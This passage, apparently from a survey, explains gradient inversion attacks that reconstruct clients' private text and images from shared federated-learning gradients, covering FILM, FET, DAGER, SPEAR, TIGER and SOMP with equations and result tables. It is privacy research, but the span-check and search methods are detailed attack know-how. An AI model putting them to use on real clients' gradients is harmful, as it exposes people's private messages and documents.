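Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on WikiText and on emails from the energy company Enron. They trained GPT-2 on each collection and attacked batches of 1 to 128 sentences. The table gives averages over 20 batches of each size, with one recovered sentence per batch.

| Batch size | WikiText ROUGE-1 | WikiText ROUGE-2 | WikiText ROUGE-L | Enron ROUGE-1 | Enron ROUGE-2 | Enron ROUGE-L |
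|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The FILM paper describes its scores for single sentences as close to 1, but that is true only of the best sentence, not the average. FILM still did far better than TAG on larger batches. With 16 WikiText sentences, its ROUGE-L was 0.27 and TAG's was 0.07. On single WikiText sentences, FILM had better ROUGE scores, but TAG recovered more of the names and dates (43% against 25%). TAG recovers scattered words from the gradient, including names, while FILM tends to replace an unlikely name with a likelier phrase.

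Two choices in the test favoured FILM. The researchers kept only sentences that pretrained GPT-2 found fairly predictable, with a perplexity below 50, so the test contained few odd sentences that a language model would get wrong. They also assumed a clean bag of words. They report perfect precision and recall for the rule "keep every non-zero row", on a model that uses the same matrix for input and output. Every row of that matrix's gradient is non-zero, so their attacker probably saw the input part of the gradient separately, which a client that shares one gradient per matrix would not send.

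To recover more than one sentence from a batch, the attacker repeats the search and penalises word pairs from earlier outputs. This method recovered about a third of a 16-sentence batch. The last column is the number of searches multiplied by the share of good outputs.

| Searches | Originals with ROUGE-L above 0.25 | Outputs that are good | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% | 0.5 |
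| 5 | 13% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 19% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 25% | 21% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 30% | 12% | 6 |
| 100 | 34% | 7% | 7 |

The last 50 searches added about one good output and 49 bad ones. The threshold for a good output is also low enough that unrelated sentences can pass just by sharing common words, so some of the 34% may be accidental matches.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* includes an independent test of FILM, which recovered no sentence exactly in any setting. The model in this test had no extra training on the private text, so FILM could not benefit from memorisation.

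### Fluent sentences the client never had

When the batch holds one sentence, a bag of words tightly restricts what the language model can write, because the bag contains only the words of that sentence. In a batch of 128 film reviews of at most 16 tokens each, the clients' text contained 921 different tokens, which can form a very large number of sentences that no client wrote.

FILM's best WikiText output for a batch of 128 is a false statement made entirely of the client's words. The original sentence says that a remastered game will come out on PlayStation 4, Xbox One and PC on 4 November 2016, together with *Call of Duty: Infinite Warfare*. The output says that a game "has been released" on PlayStation 4, Xbox One, PlayStation 3 and PC, dates the North American PC version to 18 November 2014, and omits the part that identifies the game. The search can only use tokens from the bag, so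 "North", "America" and "2014" all occur somewhere in the batch, but probably in other sentences.

The best Enron output for a batch of 128, the sentence about Andrew Fastow, is more convincing but also wrong. It follows the original almost word for word until the end, where it gives more than $1 billion instead of $35 million. Collections of company email contain many copies and variants of the same news item, so GPT-2 may have learned the larger figure from another message. An attacker could not detect the error from the output alone, because it reads smoothly throughout.

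Image priors also produce false detail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*, attacked the averaged gradient of 30 photographs of the same person. They used a diffusion model trained on other people's faces to produce one picture that represents all 30. A face detector found a face in every result and in 95% of the original photographs. But a classifier identified the person's gender correctly in only 71% of the results, compared with 94% of the originals. Li and colleagues warn that the prior tends to hallucinate when it fills in detail.

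The face and the Enron sentence both go wrong because the prior fills the gaps with whatever is typical. But the image attack keeps comparing gradients while the diffusion model improves the picture, which penalises a face that strays too far from the client's photographs. FILM makes no such comparison once it has the words. The errors also do different harm, since a friend may still recognise the person from a slightly wrong face, whereas a wrong sum of money is a specific false claim about someone.

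When the gradient comes from a single sentence, the attacker can at least check the reconstruction against the bag of words. In the original of one WikiText example, a baseball player named Chance bats .154 in the 1907 World Series, which the Cubs win. FILM returned "Though in the World Series, the Cubs defeated the Tigers in four games." This is true and fluent, but "Chance", "batted" and "1907" are left in the bag, so the attacker knows that a name and a year are missing. With 128 sentences, leftover words are normal, so they don't show that a sentence is incomplete.

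### Letting the gradient choose the order

An attacker can keep a language model from inventing sentences by testing each candidate against the client's gradient. For the five-word example, the attacker could compute the gradient for all 60 orders and keep the order whose gradient matches. Longer sentences have too many orders to test, so the search has to be selective.

*Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning* (Gao et al., 2025) presents FET, an attack based on this idea. It reads the number of tokens and the distinct tokens from the embedding gradient, then searches for a token sequence whose gradient matches the client's. The search first explores widely different sequences, then refines the best ones with small changes. Every candidate consists of real tokens, so the search cannot make up for a wrong order by adjusting vectors, as gradient matching can. Compared with earlier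 attacks, FET raised the share of sentences recovered exactly by an average of 39% on the six-layer TinyBERT, 20% on BERT-base and 15% on BERT-large, across three datasets. The gain was largest on the smallest model, which supports LAMP's finding that small models looked safe only because the attacks on them were weak.

For decoders, the gradient of the output matrix gives word order more directly. Its row for "chased" collects the model's final vector at every place where "chased" came next, which in the example is after "The cat". An attacker who is extending "The mouse" can compute the vector for that beginning and see that it fits the row for "chased" badly, while the vector for "The cat" fits well. This works because a decoder's vector depends only on the words so far. The attacker can therefore tell apart two readings that a language model scores equally well.

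The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* adds this comparison to a beam search that also uses the language model's predictions. It then checks each finished sentence against the embedding rows of the words in that sentence. If the sentence was in the batch, the gradients it would produce for those words should match the observed rows, all at roughly the same scale. Common words such as "the" rarely match, because their rows mix contributions from many sentences, so the attacker needs only three matching words, one of them near the end of the sentence.

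On Pythia-160M, this attack recovered 100 film reviews exactly. Without the language model it recovered 48, and without the comparison with the output matrix it recovered none.

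## How a finite vocabulary makes exact recovery possible

In 2024, DAGER recovered whole batches of sentences word for word from the gradients of GPT-2, without adjusting made-up vectors or using a language model to put the words in order. Because the vocabulary is a finite list, the attacker can check whether each token in it fits the gradient of an attention layer. The check doesn't use the gradient of the embedding matrix, so a client can't prevent it by keeping that matrix fixed. The attacker also doesn't need the labels or the sentence lengths.

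### Testing a token against the attention gradient

An attention layer multiplies the token vectors by its query matrix $W_Q$, so the gradient of that matrix follows the rule for linear layers:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{T} E$$

Each row of $Z$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that enters the layer for one token in the batch, and the matching row of $E$ holds that token's error signals. Each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors, with weights from the matching column of $E$. The gradients of the key and value matrices have the same form. Weighted sums of $T$ vectors lie in a subspace of at most $T$ dimensions. An attacker who sees the columns can work out this subspace, but not yet which vectors produced it.

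The main theorem in *DAGER* gives the conditions under which the columns fill the whole subspace. Let $T$ be the total number of tokens in the batch, without padding. If $T < d$ and $E$ has rank $T$, which means that no token's error signals are a weighted sum of the other tokens' error signals, then

$$\operatorname{colspan}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q}\right) = \operatorname{rowspan}(Z)$$

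The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. As explained above, the columns lie in the span of the token vectors, so their span is a subspace of it. Multiplying by a matrix of rank $T$ doesn't lower the rank of $Z$, so both spans have the same number of dimensions. A subspace with as many dimensions as the space containing it is equal to that space, so the two spans are the same.

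A second theorem shows that a vector chosen at random lies in a subspace of fewer than $d$ dimensions with probability zero, just as a random point in a room doesn't lie exactly on a given sheet of paper. The attacker can therefore test each token in the vocabulary with a span check, which computes the token's vector, measures its distance from the subspace, and rejects the token unless that distance is practically zero.

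Suppose that $d$ is 3 and the client's text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and error signals (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3, −0.2). The gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.1&0.4\\0.1&0.3&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.1&0.4\\0.1&0.3&-0.2\\0.3&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

In each of the three columns, the first two numbers add up to the third, so all three columns lie in the plane x + y = z. Both tokens' vectors also lie in this plane, though neither is one of the columns. The attacker tests a token with the vector (1, 1, 0). The closest point in the plane is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is 1.155 away, so the attacker rejects this token. The two true tokens' vectors are at distance zero from the plane.

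The example also shows why the theorem needs both conditions. If the text had a third token outside the plane, the columns would span all three dimensions and every token in the vocabulary would pass. For BERT-base and GPT-2, this limits the attack to fewer than 768 tokens across the whole batch. If the second token's error signals were all zero, every column would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and the attacker would reject (0, 1, 1) even though it is in the text. For the same reason, DAGER misses the last token of a sentence in next-token training.

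Rounding errors keep even a true token's vector from lying exactly in the subspace, so DAGER accepts any vector within 0.00001 of the subspace at the first layer. By comparison, a random vector of length 1 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically lies about 0.7 from a subspace spanned by 391 tokens.

Embeddings are not random vectors, though, and some wrong candidates do pass. What enters the first attention layer of BERT or GPT-2 is a token's embedding plus a position embedding, so the attacker tests pairs of a token and a position. Suppose "the" comes first in one sentence and third in another, and "cat" comes third in one more. Leaving aside a normalisation step,

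$$(e_{\text{cat}} + p_3) + (e_{\text{the}} + p_1) - (e_{\text{the}} + p_3) = e_{\text{cat}} + p_1$$

so "cat" also passes as a first word. This probably explains most of the false candidates in a GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens. There, the first-layer check cut the possible first words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, when at most 32 could be right. A check at the second layer then left exactly the 32 true ones.

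A single sentence has no such overlaps, because each position occurs only once. For "The weather is nice." in BERT, testing all 30,522 tokens at all seven positions takes 213,654 checks, whereas there are about 2.5 × 10³¹ possible sequences of seven tokens. The checks also recover the word order, because each candidate is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding from the model's tables, and a token in the wrong position fails. Gradient matching could choose any vector, so it could cancel out the position embeddings.

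### Why the same check cannot pick out an image

The theorem holds for images too. If a fully connected layer receives two pictures of three pixels each, with brightness values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the attacker can recover the same plane from its gradient. But the attacker has no list of possible pictures to test against the plane. The plane also contains the average of the two pictures, (0.5, 0.5, 1), and infinitely many other points. With text, the attacker can rule out that average because no token has that vector.

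Text enters the model as tokens, each from a list of 30,522, so an attacker can test the possible tokens one at a time. Stored images are also discrete, but there are far too many possible images to test. Vision transformers split images into patches, but a single patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels still has more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible versions.

### SPEAR uses zeros where DAGER uses a vocabulary

DAGER's analysis of the gradient comes from SPEAR, which recovers batches of images exactly from the gradients of fully connected ReLU networks. For 20 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, knowing the subspace the images span reduces the problem from about three million unknown pixel values to the 400 entries of a 20-by-20 matrix, which specifies how to combine the subspace's basis vectors into the original images.

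The attacker uses ReLU to find the matrix. In an untrained network, each neuron is inactive for about half of the images, so about half of each image's error signals are zero. The attacker draws 19 neurons at random and solves for the combination that is zero at all of them. If all 19 were inactive for the same image, the result contains that image's error signals across the whole layer, about half of which are zero. If not, it is almost always a blend of several images' signals with far fewer zeros. The attacker can therefore tell whether a draw succeeded by counting zeros. For a layer of 400 neurons, *SPEAR* gives a cut-off of 39.5% zeros, which wrongly discards a true image less than once in 100,000 times.

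The attacker then uses the gradient's bias entries to determine the scale of each image. Finally, the attacker runs the recovered images through the layer and confirms that they activate the neurons the gradient indicates.

Most draws fail, and in theory a batch of 16 images needs about 180,000 draws on average. That number roughly doubles with each further image. A graphics card can make the draws quickly, and in tests on ImageNet and smaller collections SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 images, within three minutes per batch. On ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, its PSNR was 124 decibels, which means a typical error below a millionth of the brightness scale, compared with 19.6 decibels for the method of Geiping and colleagues. With only 200 neurons per layer, the share of fully recovered batches fell from 99% at 20 images to 63% at 24, because the search reached its limit on draws.

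SPEAR uses no knowledge of what pictures look like, but it depends on the exact zeros. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) points out that its guarantees don't carry over directly to activation functions that don't produce exact zeros. BERT uses one of these, GELU. DAGER doesn't depend on the activation function, and its ROUGE scores stayed above 99 when the researchers replaced GPT-2's usual function with ReLU.

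Convolutional image classifiers are harder for SPEAR because their fully connected layers come last. In a test on VGG16, one such classifier, SPEAR recovered the features entering the first fully connected layer almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The attacker then had to reconstruct the images from those features by gradient matching, and the results were only approximate, with an LPIPS distance of 0.36.

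### From words to sentences in decoders and encoders

The first-layer check gives the attacker a set of possible tokens for each position. If a batch contains "the cat sleeps" and "a dog barks", the sets are "the" or "a", "cat" or "dog", and "sleeps" or "barks". These sets allow eight sentences, but only two are in the batch.

DAGER separates them with the gradient of the second attention layer. The first layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so "cat" after "the" reaches the second layer with a different vector from "cat" after "a". The attacker can compute either vector by running a candidate through the first layer, then apply the span check as before. This takes no gradient computations, which keeps the attack practical on models with billions of parameters.

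With a decoder such as GPT-2, the attacker can check the beginning of a sentence without knowing the rest. They test "the cat", "the dog", "a cat" and "a dog", keep the two that pass, and extend each with the candidates for the third position. A wrong combination usually fails the test at its first wrong word, so the number of unfinished sentences stays close to the batch size. For eight sentences of 20 tokens, with eight candidates at each position, this takes about 1,200 tests.

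With an encoder such as BERT, the attacker has to test whole sentences, because the vector for "cat" also depends on whether "sleeps" or "barks" follows. The eight sentences of 20 tokens now require up to 8²⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁸. For $B$ sentences of up to $P$ tokens, the work of this stage grows as

$$P^3B^3d^2 \ \text{ for decoders} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^P P^2 d^2 \ \text{ for encoders}$$

The length of the sentences is a factor in the decoder's formula and an exponent in the encoder's.

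DAGER shortens the encoder search with several heuristics. The attacker infers the sentence lengths from the positions of the end markers, recovers the shortest sentence first, and then removes its tokens from the candidate sets. At each position, the attacker keeps only the tokens closest to the subspace, as many as there are sentences in the batch. If more than ten million combinations remain, the attacker tries ten million at random and returns the ones that fit best. Eight open positions with eight candidates each already exceed this limit, with 16.8 million combinations. A batch with a single sentence needs no search, because each position has only one candidate.

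### Results for one to eight sentences

The table shows DAGER's scores on the short sentences of CoLA, with ROUGE-1 first and ROUGE-2 second in each cell. The client's task was binary classification, and each result covers 100 batches.

| Model | Attack | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TAG | 7.0 / 0.5 | 8.0 / 1.4 | 7.8 / 0.8 | 5.3 / 0.4 |
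| GPT-2 | LAMP | 73.3 / 43.3 | 26.8 / 11.0 | 13.4 / 3.9 | 8.9 / 1.9 |
| GPT-2 | DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT-base | TAG | 78.9 / 10.3 | 68.9 / 7.7 | 56.3 / 6.8 | 45.9 / 3.9 |
| BERT-base | LAMP | 89.6 / 51.9 | 77.8 / 31.5 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| BERT-base | DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |

TAG and LAMP, which use gradient matching, found GPT-2 harder to attack than an encoder and recovered almost nothing from batches of eight. DAGER found GPT-2 easier. Training a decoder is therefore not safer than training an encoder, although the gradient-matching results alone could suggest that it is.

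DAGER's lead over LAMP on BERT is much larger in ROUGE-2 than in ROUGE-1, because DAGER gets the word order right whenever its search succeeds. For the single sentence "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", LAMP returned "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night" and DAGER returned the original.

DAGER's search on encoders works poorly for batches of longer sentences. Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes typically have 10 to 27 words. With eight sentences and eight candidates per position, even ten words allow about a billion combinations, of which DAGER tries at most 1%. On BERT, an encoder, its ROUGE-1 fell from 100 for one review to 66.8 for four and 37.1 for eight, where its ROUGE-2 was 11.4. On GPT-2, a decoder, ROUGE-1 stayed above 99 for all these batch sizes. DAGER also handled texts of several hundred tokens and batches of many dozens of sentences on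 decoders.

DAGER's running time depends on the model and the input. On BERT, it took a few seconds for a single CoLA sentence, while LAMP took almost seven minutes. For eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it took about two hours per batch, more than twice as long as LAMP. On GPT-2, DAGER took about two minutes per batch for the same reviews.

In *SOMP*, other researchers reran DAGER and measured scores slightly below the perfect ones from the first tests. On batches of eight CoLA sentences with GPT-2, ROUGE-1 was 99.6 and ROUGE-2 was 96.2. With GPT-J, a decoder of six billion parameters, the scores were 94.8 and 87.8. These results still support near-exact recovery from decoders.

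### TIGER turns the check into a slope

The second stage of DAGER breaks down on some newer encoders even for a single text. EmbeddingGemma, a Google encoder with about 300 million parameters that turns texts into vectors for comparison, encodes position inside the attention calculation, as Pythia does. It does so after multiplying by the query matrix, so the first-layer check reveals which tokens occur but not where. A text of 16 different tokens has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. For two such texts, Kalikman and colleagues estimate about 1.3 × 10³⁵ arrangements, so they left DAGER out of their encoder tests.

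TIGER, an attack published in June 2026, moves made-up vectors towards the subspace and uses the vocabulary only for the final lookup. The attacker can follow the slope of the distance from the subspace to improve a wrong guess gradually instead of only rejecting it.

In the three-dimensional example, the shortest path from (1, 1, 0) to the plane ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). That point satisfies the gradient, but it has the same cosine, 0.87, to both true tokens, so a final lookup could not choose between them. Without the vocabulary, the plane narrows down a token no more than it narrows down an image.

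TIGER makes up for this by using the subspaces of many layers at once. A blend of two tokens can lie in the subspace at the first layer, but that layer's calculation is nonlinear, so its output will usually miss the subspace at the second. The attacker minimises

$$\ell_{\text{forw}} = \sum_{l=1}^{15}\sum_i D\!\left(\frac{\bar z_i^{\,l}}{\|\bar z_i^{\,l}\|},\, S^l\right)^{2}$$

where $\bar z_i^{\,l}$ is the vector of token $i$ on entering layer $l$, $S^l$ is the subspace from that layer's gradient, and $D$ is the distance between them. Recovery improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off at 10 to 15.

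In a decoder, each vector depends only on the ones before it, so the attacker recovers them in order. Every sentence in a batch has a valid first token, and separate searches could easily find the same one, so the attacker penalizes directions used by first tokens found earlier.

With an encoder, the attacker has to adjust all the vectors together, and the formula above can give a wrong answer a distance of zero. In the example, the answer "(1, 0, 1) twice" lies in the plane, so its distance is zero even though it misses the second token. TIGER therefore adds a backward term, which penalizes recovered vectors that don't span the observed subspace. Two copies of (1, 0, 1) span only a line in the plane, so the penalty is large. On batches of four texts with 32 tokens each, removing the backward term lowered ROUGE-1 from 72.2 to 41.4. In three out of ten attacks without it, all four reconstructions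 were versions of the same text.

The next table compares the attacks on undefended gradients for texts of 16 tokens. Gemma 3 4B is a Google decoder with about four billion parameters, trained here on next-token prediction. EmbeddingGemma was trained on two-way classification with random labels. The first number is ROUGE-1 and the second is ROUGE-L.

| Batch size | Gemma 3 4B, DAGER | Gemma 3 4B, TIGER | EmbeddingGemma, LAMP | EmbeddingGemma, TIGER |
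|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 / 93.7 | 98.8 / 98.8 | 9.8 / 9.8 | 90.8 / 86.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 / 92.2 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 15.2 / 12.6 | 87.8 / 75.9 |
| 4 | 90.6 / 90.4 | 99.1 / 99.1 | 16.0 / 12.2 | 80.9 / 66.6 |
| 8 | 85.8 / 85.7 | 92.2 / 92.2 | 18.5 / 15.2 | 71.0 / 56.7 |

On the encoder, TIGER found most of the tokens in settings where LAMP found hardly any, even though Kalikman and colleagues tuned LAMP for this model and gave it Gemma 3 as its language model. TIGER recovers the order of the tokens less reliably, as the gap between its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores shows. Kalikman and colleagues suggest adding a language model afterwards to rearrange the recovered tokens, much as LAMP does.

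Each setting was tested on only ten batches, so the single-text row covers ten texts. TIGER also assumes a better-informed attacker than DAGER does, one who knows the number of texts and their lengths. The clients' texts and the statistics behind the starting vectors both came from Wikipedia. That overlap seems harmless, because statistics from film reviews gave an almost identical ROUGE-1 on the encoder (71.9 against 72.2).

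### When a finite vocabulary helps

TIGER's lead over DAGER on Gemma 3 may come partly from how the two attacks handle errors, so it doesn't establish that the vocabulary is inessential to recovering text from decoders. DAGER builds each sentence from tokens that have passed the check, so if the check wrongly rejects one true token, the rest of that sentence is usually lost. Kalikman and colleagues had to loosen DAGER's second-layer threshold on this model from 0.001 to 0.1, because stricter values discarded true tokens. TIGER returns a token for every position, whether or not it is correct. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this tolerance from any effect of how the attacks use the vocabulary.

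TIGER still needs the vocabulary to correct small errors in its final lookup. During the search, though, a finite vocabulary helps only if the attacker can check small pieces of text separately. In a decoder, the attacker can check one token at a time. In an encoder with position embeddings, the attacker can narrow down the words at each position but must then check whole sentences, and a failed check doesn't show which word to change. With EmbeddingGemma, the attacker doesn't even know the positions. Searching without the vocabulary helped most there, but it sacrificed exactness.

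In SOMP, the attacker still searches the vocabulary, but ranks tokens by their distance from the subspace instead of accepting or rejecting each one. They measure this distance separately for each attention head, one of the parallel parts into which a model divides its attention. They then build candidate sentences from the best tokens using the model's own predictions, compute each candidate's gradient, and pick the few whose gradients add up to the client's. On batches of eight CoLA sentences with GPT-J, ROUGE-1 was 98.7 for SOMP and 94.8 for DAGER.

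In another 2026 study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, the attacker sees the internal vectors of a small GPT-2 instead of a gradient. The search adjusts continuous vectors and replaces them with tokens only once, at the end. The mismatch between the chosen tokens' vectors and the observed ones was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for exact reconstructions than for failed ones, so an attacker could tell whether a reconstruction was exact without seeing the original. Photographs have no such gap because the mismatch shrinks gradually as the picture improves. The gap for text may be much narrower in federated learning, because gradients mix the tokens of a whole batch and internal vectors do not.

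## Sentence length and the number of sentences in a batch

An image classifier's first layer takes a whole photograph as one input, whereas an attention layer takes each token of a sentence as a separate input, and its weight gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens. Lengthening a sentence therefore mixes more contributions into the gradient, much as adding photographs to a batch does. The attacks of 2021 and 2022 worked best on sentences of five to ten words and did much worse on longer ones. DAGER later recovered a 512-token text without error, but it fails when the total number of tokens in the batch is about equal to the dimension of the model's vectors.

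### Why a long sentence resembles a batch

In the rule for linear layers, a review of 24 tokens and three sentences of eight tokens each both give the input matrix $X$ 24 rows. The sum does not show where one sentence ends and the next begins.

Fowl and colleagues point out that this holds throughout a transformer. All its trained weights act on one token at a time. The only step that involves the whole sequence is the comparison of queries with keys, which has no weights of its own and therefore no gradient to share. This is the basis of their comparison, mentioned earlier, between 512 tokens and 512 averaged images.

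Comparing a 512-token text to a batch of 512 photographs overstates the attacker's difficulty in one respect. Unlike the photographs, the tokens have an order, and the attacker knows BERT's position embedding for each of the 512 positions.

A batch of several sentences also leaves the attacker to sort the recovered words into sentences, a difficulty that a single long text lacks.

### Gradient matching on longer sentences

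In 2021, Deng and colleagues tested how text length affects recovery. They ran TAG on an untrained six-layer TinyBERT, using CoLA sentences of up to ten words and texts of more than 50 words from RTE, a collection of news and Wikipedia passages. ROUGE-1 was 30.8 for the short sentences and 13.4 for the long texts, and ROUGE-2 was 6.4 and 1.1, respectively. They describe the ROUGE-1 gap as threefold, but their figures give a factor of 2.3.

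TAG recovered 34.1% of the tokens in the short sentences and 22.7% in the long texts. That is roughly three tokens out of ten in a short sentence and 11 out of 50 in a long text, although a long text also contains more common words that the attack could guess by chance. The two collections differ in style as well as length. The attack also ran for at most 1,000 iterations on both, even though a 50-token text has five times as many numbers to adjust as a 10-token one.

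Fowl and colleagues used a small three-layer transformer for a cleaner test of text length. It was cleaner because they took the texts of every length from Wikipedia articles. They counted a token as recovered only if TAG put it in the right place. The share of tokens recovered fell below 20% almost immediately as the texts grew, and soon approached zero.

LAMP recovered more text, but it also did worse on longer sentences. The table shows its ROUGE-2 scores on BERT-base for three datasets, three batch sizes and both distance measures that Balunović and colleagues tried.

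| Collection | Typical length in words | Distance | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 5–9 | cosine | 51.9 | 29.5 | 14.5 |
| CoLA | 5–9 | TAG's | 47.5 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| SST-2 | 3–13 | cosine | 56.9 | 37.0 | 23.4 |
| SST-2 | 3–13 | TAG's | 57.4 | 45.8 | 32.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 14–27 | cosine | 16.3 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 14–27 | TAG's | 10.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

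The cosine distance matched or beat TAG's distance on single sentences, but TAG's distance did better on batches. On batches of two film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, LAMP no longer recovered more words than TAG, whose ROUGE-1 was slightly higher (47.4 against 46.3).

These results roughly support the idea that one long sentence is about as hard to recover as a small batch of short ones. Four CoLA sentences total about 28 words, and one Rotten Tomatoes review has about 20. LAMP's best ROUGE-1 was 66.2 for the four sentences and 64.7 for the single review. The film reviews may also be harder to recover because their wording is less predictable than that of CoLA's textbook examples.

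### What a good score on a short sentence shows

Chance recovers more of the word order in short sentences than in long ones. Suppose an attacker has all $n$ words of a sentence, all different, and puts them in random order. Each adjacent pair in the original then has a $1/n$ chance of reappearing, so the expected ROUGE-2 is $100/n$, which is 20 for a sentence of five words, 14 for seven and 5 for twenty.

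TAG's ROUGE-2 of 10.2 on CoLA is therefore no better than that of a random shuffle. LAMP without its language model scored 26.6 on CoLA and 9.9 on Rotten Tomatoes, about twice the score of a random shuffle on each. With the language model, it scored 51.9 and 16.3. This score is about three times lower on Rotten Tomatoes than on CoLA, but so is the score of a random shuffle. The fall in ROUGE-1 from 89.6 to 64.7 is better evidence that longer sentences are harder to recover, because word order does not affect ROUGE-1.

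Once an attacker has the words of a five-word sentence, their order also adds little information. There are at most 120 possible orders, and a language model can rank them all without using the gradients. Much of the word order that LAMP recovered on CoLA therefore probably came from GPT-2 rather than from the gradients.

A high ROUGE-1 on a short sentence is good evidence of leakage, and a high ROUGE-2 adds much less. An attacker can guess some common words, and one who returned "the is a of" for every four-word sentence would score a ROUGE-1 of 50 on "the weather is nice". In practice, though, failed searches score far lower than that. TAG's ROUGE-1 on single CoLA sentences was 7.0 when the model was GPT-2, while LAMP reached 86.7 on BERT even without a language model.

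The attacker in LAMP also knew the length of each sentence. This matters little for a single film review, because *DAGER* reports that LAMP took about ten minutes per review on BERT, so trying the 14 lengths from 14 to 27 words would take two and a half hours. A batch of four reviews has 2,380 possible combinations of lengths, and trying them all at 18 minutes each would take a month. If the attacker also had to guess the four labels, the search would take more than a year.

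DAGER needs neither the lengths nor the labels.

### From sentence length to total tokens

For DAGER, sentence length matters much less than $T$, the total number of tokens in the batch, because the span check rules out nothing once $T$ reaches the hidden dimension $d$.

For GPT-2 and BERT-base, $d$ is 768. The GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens described earlier uses about half of this limit. Doubling it to 64 similar sentences would give 782 tokens, just over the limit. A batch of 32 sentences fits if they average fewer than 24 tokens, a batch of 64 if they average fewer than 12, and a batch of 128 if they average fewer than six.

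DAGER's results on Rotten Tomatoes follow this count closely. In each table cell, the first number is the average length in tokens at which the batch would reach $d$, and the second is DAGER's ROUGE-1.

| Model | $d$ | 32 reviews | 64 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 24 / 98.0 | 12 / 2.8 | 6 / 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 40 / 100.0 | 20 / 44.1 | 10 / 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 128 / 100.0 | 64 / 97.9 | 32 / 99.7 |

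These reviews typically have 10 to 27 words, and a tokenizer usually produces somewhat more tokens than words. GPT-2 therefore has room for 32 of them but not 64. GPT-2 Large gives an intermediate score at 64, probably because only some batches fit within its limit. LLaMA-2 has room for all 128. The attack works on larger batches when sentences are shorter. On CoLA, it still recovered everything from GPT-2 at 64 sentences, and ROUGE-1 fell to 30.3 only at 128.

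On film reviews, recovery from GPT-2 fell from near-perfect to almost nothing when the batch doubled, although the paper describes the loss beyond the limit as gradual. To reduce this loss, the attacker keeps at most $d - 20$ dimensions of the observed subspace (748 for GPT-2), dropping the weakest, so that some wrong tokens still fail the check. This helps when the batch is close to the limit. It raised ROUGE-1 from 75.0 to 92.9 for 64 SST-2 sentences, but only from 0 to 2.8 for 64 Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

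A single long text stays within the limit. DAGER perfectly recovered legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, from GPT-2's gradients, one at a time. LAMP, which uses gradient matching, had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1 in the same setting. The comparison with 512 averaged images suggested that such a text would be out of reach, which was true for gradient matching but not for DAGER.

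BERT accepts at most 512 tokens per text, so a single text can't reach its limit of 768 total tokens, but two full-length texts would exceed it. In practice, the number of sentences is the tighter constraint for an encoder. DAGER's search on BERT breaks down on eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which total roughly 200 tokens, about a quarter of the limit.

Larger models have longer vectors, so an attacker can recover larger batches from their gradients. A client can hide 64 film reviews on GPT-2 by averaging their gradients, but nearly all of them would be exposed on LLaMA-2. Recovering a batch of 128 reviews took about five hours on one A100 graphics card, while a single review took less than five minutes.

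### Selecting sentences by their gradients

*SOMP*, published in March 2026, targets batches of long texts, where DAGER performs worse. The attacker chooses among the candidate sentences one at a time, starting with the one whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. After each choice, they refit the weights of all the sentences chosen so far, subtract those sentences' contribution from the client's gradient, and look for the candidate that best matches the remainder. They stop when they have as many sentences as the batch contains or when the remainder is close to zero.

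This stage uses far more of the gradient than the span check does. It compares gradients with millions of entries, and it solves for one weight per candidate sentence instead of a vector per token. But it can select only sentences proposed by the earlier stages, which still rely on the attention gradients. Of the parts the researchers removed one at a time, this selection step mattered most, especially for larger batches.

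The attack was tested on IMDB film reviews, each cut to at most 512 tokens. Each cell lists ROUGE-1 first and ROUGE-2 second.

| Reviews | GPT-2, DAGER | GPT-2, SOMP | GPT-J, DAGER | GPT-J, SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 / 94.0 | 99.6 / 94.4 | 99.2 / 94.3 | 99.5 / 96.5 |
| 2 | 87.2 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 | 93.2 / 72.0 | 98.3 / 93.6 |
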